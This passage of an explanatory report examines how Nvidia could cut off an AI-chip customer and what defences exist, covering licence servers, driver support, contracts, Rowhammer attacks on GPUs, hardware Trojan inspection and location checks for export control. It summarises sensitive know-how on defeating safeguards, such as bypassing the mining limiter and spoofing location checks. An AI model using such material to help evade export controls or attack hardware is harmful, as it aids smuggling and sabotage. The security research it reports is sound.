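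A restart could cut the seven-day grace period short. A virtual machine returns its licence when it shuts down, so one that restarts after the cutoff would presumably count as unlicensed and have only 20 minutes. A power failure on the second day could therefore end the grace period for a whole cluster.

### Licence servers in the cloud and on site

Nvidia alone runs the cloud version of the licence server. According to its FAQ, customers cannot even restart the server. Nvidia suggests this version to customers whose policies allow it, because it is much simpler to set up. Nvidia could directly end a customer's permission by closing the account or no longer answering licence requests. Every virtual machine that relied on the server would then run out its grace period.

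The on-site version has no connection to Nvidia. An administrator downloads a licence file from the company's portal and loads it by hand onto the server, which then issues licences over the local network. Since version 3.4 of the system, the file has been valid for three years from the day it is downloaded, according to Nvidia's licence-system guide. An on-site server therefore doesn't prevent the loss of permission but delays it by up to three years, depending on when the owner last downloaded a file.

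The guide requires an accurate date and time, and the licence agreement forbids customers to bypass technical limits, but neither establishes whether an owner could get around a licence's time limit by setting the server's clock back. A machine without a network connection can use another kind of licence, a file that the administrator installs on it. The machine then does not depend on a licence server, but the owner still has to get the file from Nvidia beforehand and check how long it lasts.

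The protection could end early if the driver and licence server versions become incompatible, or if the owner loses access to updates. According to Nvidia's release notes, licence servers at version 3.3 or earlier cannot license version 18 or later of the virtual-GPU driver, or version 6 or later of AI Enterprise. An owner who upgraded the driver after a cutoff without having saved a newer licence server could therefore lose a working licence. Nvidia's support schedule for on-site servers limits updates and security patches to customers with an active support subscription.

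An owner could also lose the server itself. Each licence file belongs to a particular installation, so the owner might be unable to load it onto a newly built replacement without Nvidia's help. Nvidia lets customers link up to nine on-site servers so that another takes over if one fails. For an owner worried about a cutoff, even a second server would reduce this risk at little cost.

Nvidia retired an older generation of licence servers on 31 July 2023, and customers whose virtual-GPU software could not use the new system had to upgrade. This was routine product management, and Nvidia gave notice and offered a replacement. But a customer that Nvidia had cut off would have had no official way to switch to the new system.

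### AI Enterprise subscriptions and contract terms

AI Enterprise is Nvidia's paid bundle of AI software and support, priced per GPU. A subscription gives the customer the right to use the software, access to new versions and security patches, and help from Nvidia's engineers. All of these end if the customer does not renew. Only the virtual-GPU part has a documented mechanism that slows the machine, so other installed programs would probably keep running without a valid licence. The ordinary driver comes under a separate agreement with no end date.

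Each H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL card comes with a five-year subscription to AI Enterprise, according to Nvidia's AI Enterprise licensing guide. The five years begin 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server maker, whether or not the customer has installed it, so the subscription for a card shipped on 1 January 2023 ends in about April 2028. Nvidia also sells a perpetual licence, which lets the customer keep using the last supported version of the software after the support period ends.

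Nvidia's Software License Agreement (2026), which covers AI Enterprise and virtual GPUs, allows the company to end even a perpetual licence early, with advance written notice, if it reasonably judges this necessary to comply with laws and regulations. The agreement sets no minimum notice period for such a termination. A customer who misses a payment has five days to correct it, so financial sanctions that blocked a bank transfer could lead to termination, as an export order could. After termination, the customer must promptly stop using the software and destroy all copies, and Nvidia may ask for written confirmation.

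The driver licence is shorter and in some ways harsher. It is revocable, and it ends automatically, without notice, if the customer breaks any of its terms, including the duty to comply with US export law. It also ends if the customer sues Nvidia over the driver. Here too, the customer must then destroy every copy. Archived drivers could therefore still work but no longer be lawful to use. That would probably stop a European hospital or an international bank from using them, but it would restrain a government already in open conflict with the United States much less.

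Both agreements require compliance with export controls. The enterprise agreement names Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and three Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine as restricted destinations, and separately bars exports to military users. China is not among the listed destinations, but the agreement states that the list can change.

In the enterprise agreement, Nvidia also warrants that, to its knowledge, the software contains no malicious code at delivery, including "time bombs" or "disabling code" that would make it unusable. This warranty bears directly on the accusations about the H20, and it carries more legal weight than a blog post because a customer could take Nvidia to court over it. But it covers only enterprise software, not chips, and only what Nvidia knows. If the warranty proved false, Nvidia would only have to repair or replace the software, or end the licence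 and refund unused fees. Nvidia makes no equivalent promise about the driver, which all these chips need. It supplies the driver "as is" and limits its total liability to five dollars.

### How support runs out

An owner with no virtual GPUs would first notice a cutoff when updates stopped arriving. Nvidia groups its data-centre drivers into branches. Its *Driver Lifecycle* sets out one year of fixes for an ordinary production branch and three years for a long-term one, with new releases every quarter. Early-adopter branches have no set support period.

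Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists the dates when support ends for four driver branches. As of December 2026, support has ended for two of them.

| Driver branch | Type | End of support | Newest CUDA generation without an add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2026 | 12 |
| R580 | Long-term | June 2028 | 13 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 | 13 |
| R610 | Early-adopter | August 2026 | 13 |

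After support ends, the driver keeps running, but Nvidia stops issuing fixes for it. The same dates apply to customers on good terms with the company, but they can move to a newer branch. A cutoff therefore harms an owner by preventing that move. For a cluster on R595, this would begin to matter in March 2027. Nvidia (2026) issued an R580 release on 15 June, and that branch has another two years of fixes from that month, but a cut-off owner would have no official access to them.

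The most immediate drawback of keeping an old driver is missing security fixes. Attackers can study each published fix to learn what was wrong with the older driver, so an unpatched cluster becomes easier to attack over time. The danger is greatest for a cloud company that runs strangers' programs. The operator of a closed network with a few trusted users can keep an old driver for longer, and refusing new firmware also closes off one possible route of attack.

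Old chips lose software support too. CUDA 13 dropped the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, so its compiler cannot build programs for them. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* says these chips will not "suddenly stop working". Programs from CUDA 12.9 or earlier still run on them, and R580, the last driver branch that supports them, will receive fixes until mid-2028. Volta came out in 2017, so it got about eight years of new CUDA releases and will get about eleven years of driver fixes. If Nvidia supports Hopper, which came out in 2022, for as long, new CUDA releases for it would end in about 2030 and driver fixes in about 2033. Nvidia has not committed to this, and the estimate is based on one earlier generation.

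Independent AI software tends to follow Nvidia's decisions about which chips to support. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training AI models, dropped support for Volta chips from one of its standard builds because Nvidia's cuDNN library had done so (*Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*). PyTorch kept an older build, based on CUDA 12.6, for owners of those chips.

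Nvidia's R535 driver is a three-year branch whose support ended in June 2026, so it dates from about mid-2023. By spring 2026, the default build of PyTorch, the leading framework, used CUDA 13, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* (2026). An owner whose driver had been frozen at R535 for about three years could not run that build without an add-on from Nvidia, but could run the CUDA 12.6 build of the same release.

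A cutoff by Nvidia would not by itself stop anyone from downloading PyTorch, which comes from public servers that Nvidia doesn't run. Owners of a cluster cut off from Nvidia's updates could keep installing new AI software until it required a newer driver. Those with capable engineers could then build PyTorch themselves against their archived copy of CUDA, but this would take more work as new versions of PyTorch became less compatible with that copy.

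### A 10,000-GPU cluster after a cutoff

To compare the possible outcomes, suppose an owner runs 10,000 H200 GPUs in 1,250 Linux servers on the R580 driver. On 5 December 2026, the owner loses all contact with Nvidia, including downloads, licences and support. The example ignores hardware failures, which would shrink all three versions of the cluster equally. It also assumes that the owner ignores any contractual duty to stop using the software, and that the owner's AI Enterprise subscriptions would otherwise have lasted more than three years.

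In the first version, the owner runs ordinary drivers on bare metal and has archived all its software. In the second, the owner uses virtual GPUs with an on-site licence server and downloaded a new licence file the day before the cutoff. In the third, it uses virtual GPUs with Nvidia's cloud licence server.

| Time after cutoff | Plain servers, archived software | Virtual GPUs, on-site licences | Virtual GPUs, cloud licences |
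|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | All chips run (documented: Nvidia supports air-gapped sites) | All chips run (documented) | Machines already on keep full speed (documented); restarted ones drop to idle after 20 minutes (inferred) |
| Day 90 | All run (inferred); about one quarterly driver update missed (documented schedule) | All run (documented); driver and licence-server updates missed (documented schedule) | All degraded since day 7 (documented), unless the owner has moved to bare metal (inferred) |
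| Year 1 | All run, and most new AI software still works (inferred); about four updates missed (documented schedule) | All run (documented), with the same limits on new software (inferred) | Idle, or running as plain servers (inferred) |
| Year 3 | Archived programs still run, but some new software needs a newer driver (inferred); R580 fixes ended for everyone in June 2028 (documented) | Licence file has expired (documented); chips drop to idle after any grace period (inferred) | Idle, or running as plain servers with the same ageing software (inferred) |

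The inference about plain servers after year 1 is fairly strong. It assumes that software which already runs offline will continue to do so, and neither the start-up sequence nor the driver licence sets a date when that would change. The on-site column is less certain because it assumes the owner downloaded a licence file recently. If the last download was in January 2024, the file would expire in January 2027 and the cluster would be idle by day 90.

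The cloud-licensed cluster would have serious problems within a week, but the chips would be undamaged. The owner could shut down the virtual machines, remove the virtual-GPU software, install the ordinary driver and run jobs on bare metal. Nvidia's documentation supports each part of this plan, although it contains no procedure for a hostile cutoff. The change might set back a laboratory training its own models by days or weeks. A cloud company that rents fractions of a chip to many customers would lose much of its product.

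Recovery would be much faster if the owner had already saved the ordinary driver, even though the cluster did not use it. A useful archive would also contain the matching kernel-module source, firmware, CUDA libraries and AI frameworks, and a licence-server installer. The owner can then rehearse a cutoff by blocking all outside connections, wiping one server, rebuilding it from the archive and running a training job for longer than the licence grace period.

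## What security research shows about hidden controls

Evidence about a hidden shutdown function has to come from testing chips, attacking them or taking them apart. Published work of this kind shows that hostile programs can crash some Nvidia cards, and Nvidia has sold cards designed to slow down. But nobody appears to have published a demonstration of an outsider switching off an AI chip in its owner's data centre without first getting a program onto the machine. The research reveals much less about closed firmware and the silicon itself, where a well-hidden shutdown function would most likely be.

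### Functions that can cripple a chip

A remote shutdown needs a function in the chip that can stop or cripple it. Some Hopper GPUs have a documented function that permanently switches off part of the hardware. According to an Nvidia advisory, the company's diagnostics can deactivate a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that nobody can reset. This lets a GPU with one bad channel keep working instead of going back to Nvidia. Someone has to run the diagnostics, so this is not a remote control, but it shows that software can make a lasting physical change to an installed chip.

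The repair can also interfere with attestation, which uses a signed report to verify a chip's identity and software state. The repair changes the hardware measurements in that report, so a healthy, genuine GPU could fail the check with certain older drivers.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, software can change some settings without new firmware, including error correction in the chip's memory. Turning off error correction would make a training job's results less reliable and some attacks on the memory easier, without stopping the job.

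### The 2021 mining limiter

Nvidia has openly sold chips that ran one kind of program slowly. In early 2021, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that few were left for video gamers. Miners repeat one type of calculation as fast as they can, and the number they complete each second is the hash rate. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50%.

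*NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reports that the driver recognised mining from the calculations running on the chip. Smith and Cutress did not know whether the driver then lowered the chip's clock speed or blocked miners from using half the hardware. Nvidia relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware to stop owners from removing the limiter. It also said that going back to an older driver would not remove the limit, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

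Nvidia announced the limit a week before the card went on sale on 25 February, so buyers knew about it in advance. In May the company extended it to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling explained in the Nvidia blog post *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that those cards carried the label "Lite Hash Rate" on the box and in shop listings.

Cards that people already owned kept their full speed. Nvidia told PC Gamer that it was not slowing them (*Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*). Smith and Cutress pointed out that Nvidia could have done little about those cards anyway, since their owners could keep their existing drivers. The same applies to an AI cluster owner who has archived a working driver and declines a new one.

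The mining limiter on Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060 first failed within three weeks of the card's launch, through Nvidia's own mistake. In March 2021 the company released a developer driver that lacked much of the limiting code. The cards accepted it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver with a valid signature (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The driver had no expiry date, so Nvidia could remove the download but could not stop existing copies from working. The damage was limited because some of the driver's other mining checks still worked, and because industrial miners mostly used Linux and the driver was for Windows.

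Outsiders took longer to defeat the limiter themselves. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that one mining program recovered about 70% of full speed and that another, from the company NiceHash, later reached 100% on an RTX 3080 Ti. Cibean reported in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that the NiceHash software worked on most of the limited cards, which had by then been on sale for more than a year.

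In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not use GPU mining. About a month later, Nvidia removed the mining limiter from its RTX 30-series GPUs through an ordinary driver update. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that a test card's rate rose from 75 to 103 million hashes per second. The limiter was meant to halve the rate, but the old rate was 73% of the new one, probably because mining software already got around part of the limit.

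The limiter shows that Nvidia can make a chip detect a workload and slow it down without a network connection. It did not let Nvidia slow a particular customer's card on a chosen day, and owners eventually undid it. But a year at half speed would badly hurt a company training AI models, and Nvidia could build a stricter limit into the firmware, which a driver released by mistake might not disable. A secret limit would be harder to sustain than a public one, because operators of AI clusters measure their training speed closely and would notice a large drop.

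### Ways for an outsider to reach the chip

An outsider also needs a way to reach the chip. Intruders often get into computers through flaws, which are mistakes that let people do things the maker never intended. A backdoor can have exactly the same effect but is deliberate. The code alone may not reveal which it is, so investigators also have to consider how the maker behaves. If the maker promptly fixes the hole and tells its customers, it was probably a mistake. Nvidia made a similar distinction in its 2025 denial, which argued that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them.

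Nvidia regularly publishes security fixes. In May 2026 it fixed 14 vulnerabilities in its Windows and Linux software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The most severe, rated 8.8 out of 10, could let an attacker run code, steal data or crash the system. The official record of another driver flaw published that month lists similar effects but no known attacks, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026). The UAE Cyber Security Council, whose country is building data centres with American chips, issued an advisory about both.

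An attacker needs some access to the machine to exploit the worst of these flaws, so the operator of an air-gapped cluster in the financial sector asked on Nvidia's forum whether it had to install the fix. The post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, also shows how much an owner can depend on Nvidia for advice. The operator had no Nvidia support licence, and Dell, which made the servers, had told it to ask Nvidia.

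Memory flaws are harder to fix. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that accesses one row very rapidly can disturb the charge in the next row and flip bits there. Researchers call this Rowhammer. The two most important defences are error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, and the IOMMU, a part of the server that restricts which areas of the server's main memory a GPU can reach.

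*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that Rowhammer works on an Nvidia workstation card, the RTX A6000. Several stronger attacks followed in 2026. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* described two that took over the whole server if the IOMMU was off, the default setting. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did so with the IOMMU on, but only with error correction off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then succeeded with error correction on as well.

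| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Where researchers or Nvidia found it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst driver flaw fixed in May 2026 | Some access to the server | Linux driver | Crash, data theft or wider control of the server |
| GPUHammer, 2025 | A program on the GPU, with error correction off | RTX A6000 | AI models became less accurate |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge, 2026 | A program on the GPU, with the IOMMU off | Two Ampere cards | Full control of the server |
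| GPUBreach, 2026 | A program on the GPU, with error correction off | RTX A6000 | Full control of the server; one AI test fell from as much as 80% accuracy to 0% |
| GPUThor, 2026 | A program on the GPU | RTX A6000 with error correction on | Repeated crashes or administrator control |

GPUThor comes closest to disabling hardware. An ordinary user's program caused an uncorrectable memory error about once an hour on average, and each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. Recovery can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. The card also permanently replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare each time. After nine such errors in one bank of memory, or 512 overall, it marks itself as defective.

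TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) gives a slower rate, one reset every two hours, but reports that the card still flagged itself for return within a day. Most customers could then ask for a replacement, but a customer that Nvidia had cut off could not, so such an attack would do more lasting damage to that customer's fleet.

These attacks worked on workstation cards with GDDR memory. Large training clusters mostly use server chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in May 2026 Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on HBM chips. This may only reflect which chips researchers have tested, since Lin and colleagues also noted that an Nvidia security notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

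After GPUThor, Nvidia advised turning on error correction and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and using data-centre products where security matters most, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for American researchers. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. However, all of these attacks require someone to run a program on the target machine. That is easy on a shared cloud server, but in a closed cluster it would take an insider, an earlier break-in or infected software that staff had brought in.

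### Signed firmware and the holder of the key

Nvidia holds the key that signs the firmware, which gives it authority over the chip that an intruder lacks. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three levels of trust for the code on Ampere and earlier GPUs. The most trusted code has access to "pretty much everything on the chip". The hardware verifies this code's signature, and the code then checks the less trusted firmware. According to the same documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, an Ampere GPU verifies its firmware again after every reset.

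The GPU's signature check protects well against intruders, because someone who breaks into a server cannot produce the Nvidia signature needed to install their own firmware. The check also stops owners from replacing firmware they distrust. If Nvidia signed firmware that shut the chip down, by choice or under a government order, the chip would accept it like any other valid update. Someone who stole a copy of Nvidia's signing key could also sign such firmware.

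A signature proves who approved a file, but not that the file is harmless or that its release was intentional. Nvidia, for example, mistakenly released a driver that removed its own limit on cryptocurrency mining. An attacker who exploits a flaw in signed code may also gain that code's privileges without having the signing key.

But an update with a valid signature still has to be delivered, and the owner can decline to install it. Declining is a strong defence against a shutdown function that Nvidia adds after the sale, provided the owner controls every route by which updates arrive, including automatic update tools and the server's separate management controller.

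Refusing updates does not affect code that was already on the chip when it arrived. Specialists can study the closed GSP firmware in its compiled form, but the work is slow and they could easily miss a function disguised as routine error handling. The start-up code inside the chip is even harder to examine because it does not come as a file.

### Searching the silicon for malicious circuits

Researchers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits, such as a kill switch, a hardware Trojan. To look for Trojans, they remove material from the chip layer by layer, photograph what remains with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files, a process that destroys the chip.

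In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested the method on four real chips. One team created ten differences between each chip and its design file by adding or replacing logic cells, the small standard blocks that make up a digital circuit. Another team searched 3.41 million cells for these 40 changes and found 37. The table gives the results for each chip. A smaller number of nanometres means a newer, finer manufacturing process.

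| Manufacturing process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The three changes the team missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) later applied a better matching method to the same images and found all 40 changes. But it also identified five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library that look identical in the images and do different jobs. In most of these pairs, the cells do opposite things. For example, one might pass a signal on unchanged while the other reverses it.

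Dorschel and colleagues designed a small processor and swapped two cells in its 28 nm version. In simulation, the altered processor let any program perform operations reserved for the operating system. They did not manufacture it, and they note that more expensive imaging might tell some of the lookalike cells apart. This Trojan was always active, so someone would notice it fairly quickly in use. One that waited for a trigger would need many more changed cells, which would give inspectors more to find.

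AI chips are much harder to inspect this way. The 28 nm test covered slightly less than one square millimetre, while an H100 measures about 800 square millimetres and has far finer features. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to photograph a single H100. A government could buy more microscopes, but it would still have to sort through a huge number of false alarms.

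Both studies also assume that the original design can be trusted. They compare the chip with the designer's file to look for changes made at the factory or in transit. Chinese officials, however, suspected the designer. If Nvidia itself had put a kill switch in the H20, the switch would be in the design file too, and the chip would match the file. Investigators would have to work out what billions of transistors do and then decide whether any lack a legitimate purpose.

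Ordinary factory tests would not help much in detecting hidden controls, because engineers write them to find manufacturing defects in the intended circuit. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes Trojans that let a modified chip pass its built-in self-test.

Sampling can also miss tampering that affects only part of a shipment. If 1% of the chips contain a Trojan, an owner who destroys ten at random to inspect them has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>) of including even one bad chip. Raising that chance to 95% would mean destroying about 300 chips, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the Trojan. A clean result therefore makes crude or widespread tampering less likely, but it cannot prove that the chips still running in the data centre have no hidden function.

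### What disconnecting a cluster rules out

Owners cannot fully inspect their chips, so many would rather isolate them from outside networks. An isolated cluster cannot receive a shutdown command over the internet or report its location to Nvidia. This protects the owner against any hidden function that needs a message from outside. The isolation has to cover the management controllers and network equipment as well as the main servers, and staff still have to check the contents of any disks they bring in.

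If a cluster has to stay online, the owner can allow connections only to approved addresses and record the traffic. The records would show a server contacting an unexpected address, though encryption might hide the content. They are less useful for detecting a command hidden in expected traffic, such as a software download, and a dormant function produces no traffic to record.

An air gap does not stop a timer, such as firmware that counts the hours a chip has run and shuts the chip down at a set total. Setting a spare server's clock forward would expose a timer that relied on that clock, but not one that kept its own count inside the chip.

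A simple timer would be a poor weapon, however. Nvidia would have to install it before anyone knew which customers the US government would want to cut off, and it would stop chips in American data centres too. To spare friendly customers, Nvidia would need a way to reset or renew their chips. Thousands of administrators, including those at air-gapped sites, would then have to take part in the renewal or fail to notice it. These problems make a secret timer across a whole product line unlikely, but they are a weaker argument against tampering with one customer's shipment.

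A trigger could also arrive in the data. The mining limiter reacted to a pattern of calculations, and a malicious circuit or firmware could in principle react to a particular sequence of numbers in a program, a dataset or a downloaded AI model. An air gap would not help if staff copied a file containing the sequence into the cluster. The attacker would still have to get the file to the right owner, be confident that it would run there, and choose a sequence so rare that no other customer would set off the mechanism by accident.

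Owners can make a single trigger less damaging by running different firmware versions on different parts of the cluster and testing new files on a few machines before the rest. Neither precaution would help against a timer built into every chip's silicon. Isolation also slows security fixes, because staff have to bring each one in by hand.

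## Proposed chips that prove their location or need renewed permission

Some researchers want chipmakers to openly build in the kind of control that owners fear is hidden in their chips. Most of them hope to catch people who smuggle chips past US export controls, and some also want a way to verify future international agreements on AI. Their proposals differ widely in how much power they would give outsiders over an installed chip.

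| What an outsider could do | Example | What happens if the owner stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Learn roughly where the chip is | The chip signs a message and a trusted server times the reply | The chip keeps running, but a regulator may investigate |
| Learn how the owner uses it | The chip signs a record of how much computing a training run took | The chip keeps running, but the owner cannot prove its claims |
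| Limit its performance | The links between chips slow down after a failed check | The chip keeps running, but large training jobs slow down |
| Stop it | Offline licensing, in which the chip needs renewed permission | The chip stops when its current permission runs out |

Much of this work goes back to two reports. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The report presented a framework for "on-chip governance", which would use security features on AI chips to manage national-security risks. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, covered similar ground. Both reports only outlined offline licensing. Later in 2024, IAPS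 worked out location checking in more detail, and the computer-security specialist James Petrie did the same for offline licensing.

Since then Petrie and others have designed stronger locks for future chips, while export control researchers have focused on what the US government could use soon. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods that they think could be ready in about a year. These include inspections, customer checks and signal timing, but none of the ten slows or stops a chip.

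### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

To check a chip's location, a trusted server called a landmark, which sits at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The landmark verifies the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old answer.

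No signal can travel faster than light, so the round-trip time (RTT) sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × RTT / 2

Here d is the distance from the landmark, and v is the signal's highest possible speed. The formula divides by two because the signal goes out and back. The value of v is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum.

Suppose a chip is licensed for export to Singapore and answers a landmark server there in 5 milliseconds. It can be at most 500 km away if the signal travelled through fibre, and at most 750 km away even at the full speed of light. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at light speed, or 26 through fibre. The reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, however, because Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away.

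An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply or routing it indirectly, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because a chip in Singapore with a poor connection and a chip in Shenzhen might both take 30 milliseconds to answer.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an example using real network delays and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip must be within 933 km of the landmark and can't be in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away and a regulator would have to investigate further.

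The Tokyo result depends on assuming that the signal travelled through fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be about 1,400 km, which is enough to include Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. A smuggler would need an exceptionally fast link to exploit this, perhaps by laser between satellites, and a landmark in Tokyo would prevent it. IAPS expects that if the vacuum speed were used everywhere, the check would often fail to clear chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half the time.

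Ordinary internet connections are much slower than either limit. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which all but 0.04% of paths were slower than four-ninths of the speed of light. Some are far slower. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, about the same as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which are roughly nine times as far apart.

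Some location systems use typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit, which narrows the search area but makes cheating easier. A private fibre line can be faster than the public internet, making a chip look nearer than it is. IAPS estimated that leasing one between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Owners can also delay replies to some landmarks more than others, which shifts a location estimate based on all the replies. IAPS cites research in which added delay moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Neither trick works against a regulator who only checks whether a reply was fast enough to rule out a forbidden country.

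Satellite navigation would be more precise, but signals often fail to reach chips inside a data centre. They can also be faked, and IAPS notes that researchers did this to ordinary GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to signals that may be harder to fake, such as the authenticated ones from Europe's Galileo satellites.

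### What a location check assumes

A location check works only if the secret key never leaves the chip. If a smuggler in Shenzhen could copy the key to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could answer every challenge on time. Without the key, the Singapore computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which would take too long.

The GPU cannot run the whole exchange by itself. According to an undated implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's main processor would pass messages between the GPU and the landmarks. The designers would have to make sure that this processor could relay the signed replies but not produce them.

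Petrie says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's key sits on the chip and is "very small and difficult to remove". Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident, noting that Nvidia's confidential-computing system, which holds the key, was not designed to resist advanced physical attacks. An attacker with the chip might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope.

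Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. They tested it in 480 runs on 24 H200s. One new run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%.

Each run took about 2.9 seconds, a serious drawback for a check that depends on milliseconds. If an owner could make the program run 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would let a signal travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. That is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge this danger, and they have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same when the chip moves or its temperature changes.

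The landmarks' reports must also be accurate. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a computer's apparent position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a method that can tolerate some false reports.

Finally, the chip has to be switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing cannot detect a diversion while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship. It does not work for an air-gapped cluster either. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, which argues for a US bill on location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits for such sites.

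Visits can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to hide that the real machines had gone to China. One alternative to visits is to pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office.

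### Tests of location checking

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, using servers that Google rents out. Avellar and Grunewald describe an H100 prototype as "rudimentary". Neither source gives an accuracy figure.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) give figures from tests on rented GPUs in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They used landmarks from public measurement networks and checked whether the delays fitted the location the cloud company claimed. They also tried a list of false locations around the world to see how many the delays ruled out.

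| Test | Landmarks used | Tightest distance limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Accepted Sofia, but could not rule out Reykjavik |
| V100 GPU | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |
| B200 GPU | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |

The B200 result was precise because one landmark was close enough to get a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. A 169th landmark had a measured delay that was physically impossible for its registered position, so Alpay and Alpay discarded it. A working system would need landmarks with verified positions.

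These tests support the network half of the proposal better than the chip half. Alpay and Alpay timed replies from the server that held the GPU rather than a signature from the GPU. They identified the GPU separately, by measuring how quickly its parts could reach its memory. They also assumed that the host would cooperate, which a smuggler would not do.

Studies of ordinary computers have reached similar accuracy. The implementation outline cites a median error under 100 km in Europe, and *BFT-PoLoc* reports locations within 100 km across much of the area it tested. This is easily enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but distinguishing Gdansk from Kaliningrad would require landmarks very close by.

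Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give higher figures of up to $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That range matches a later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. According to The Decoder, Nvidia has since developed an optional version of the same idea, which times replies to its own servers.

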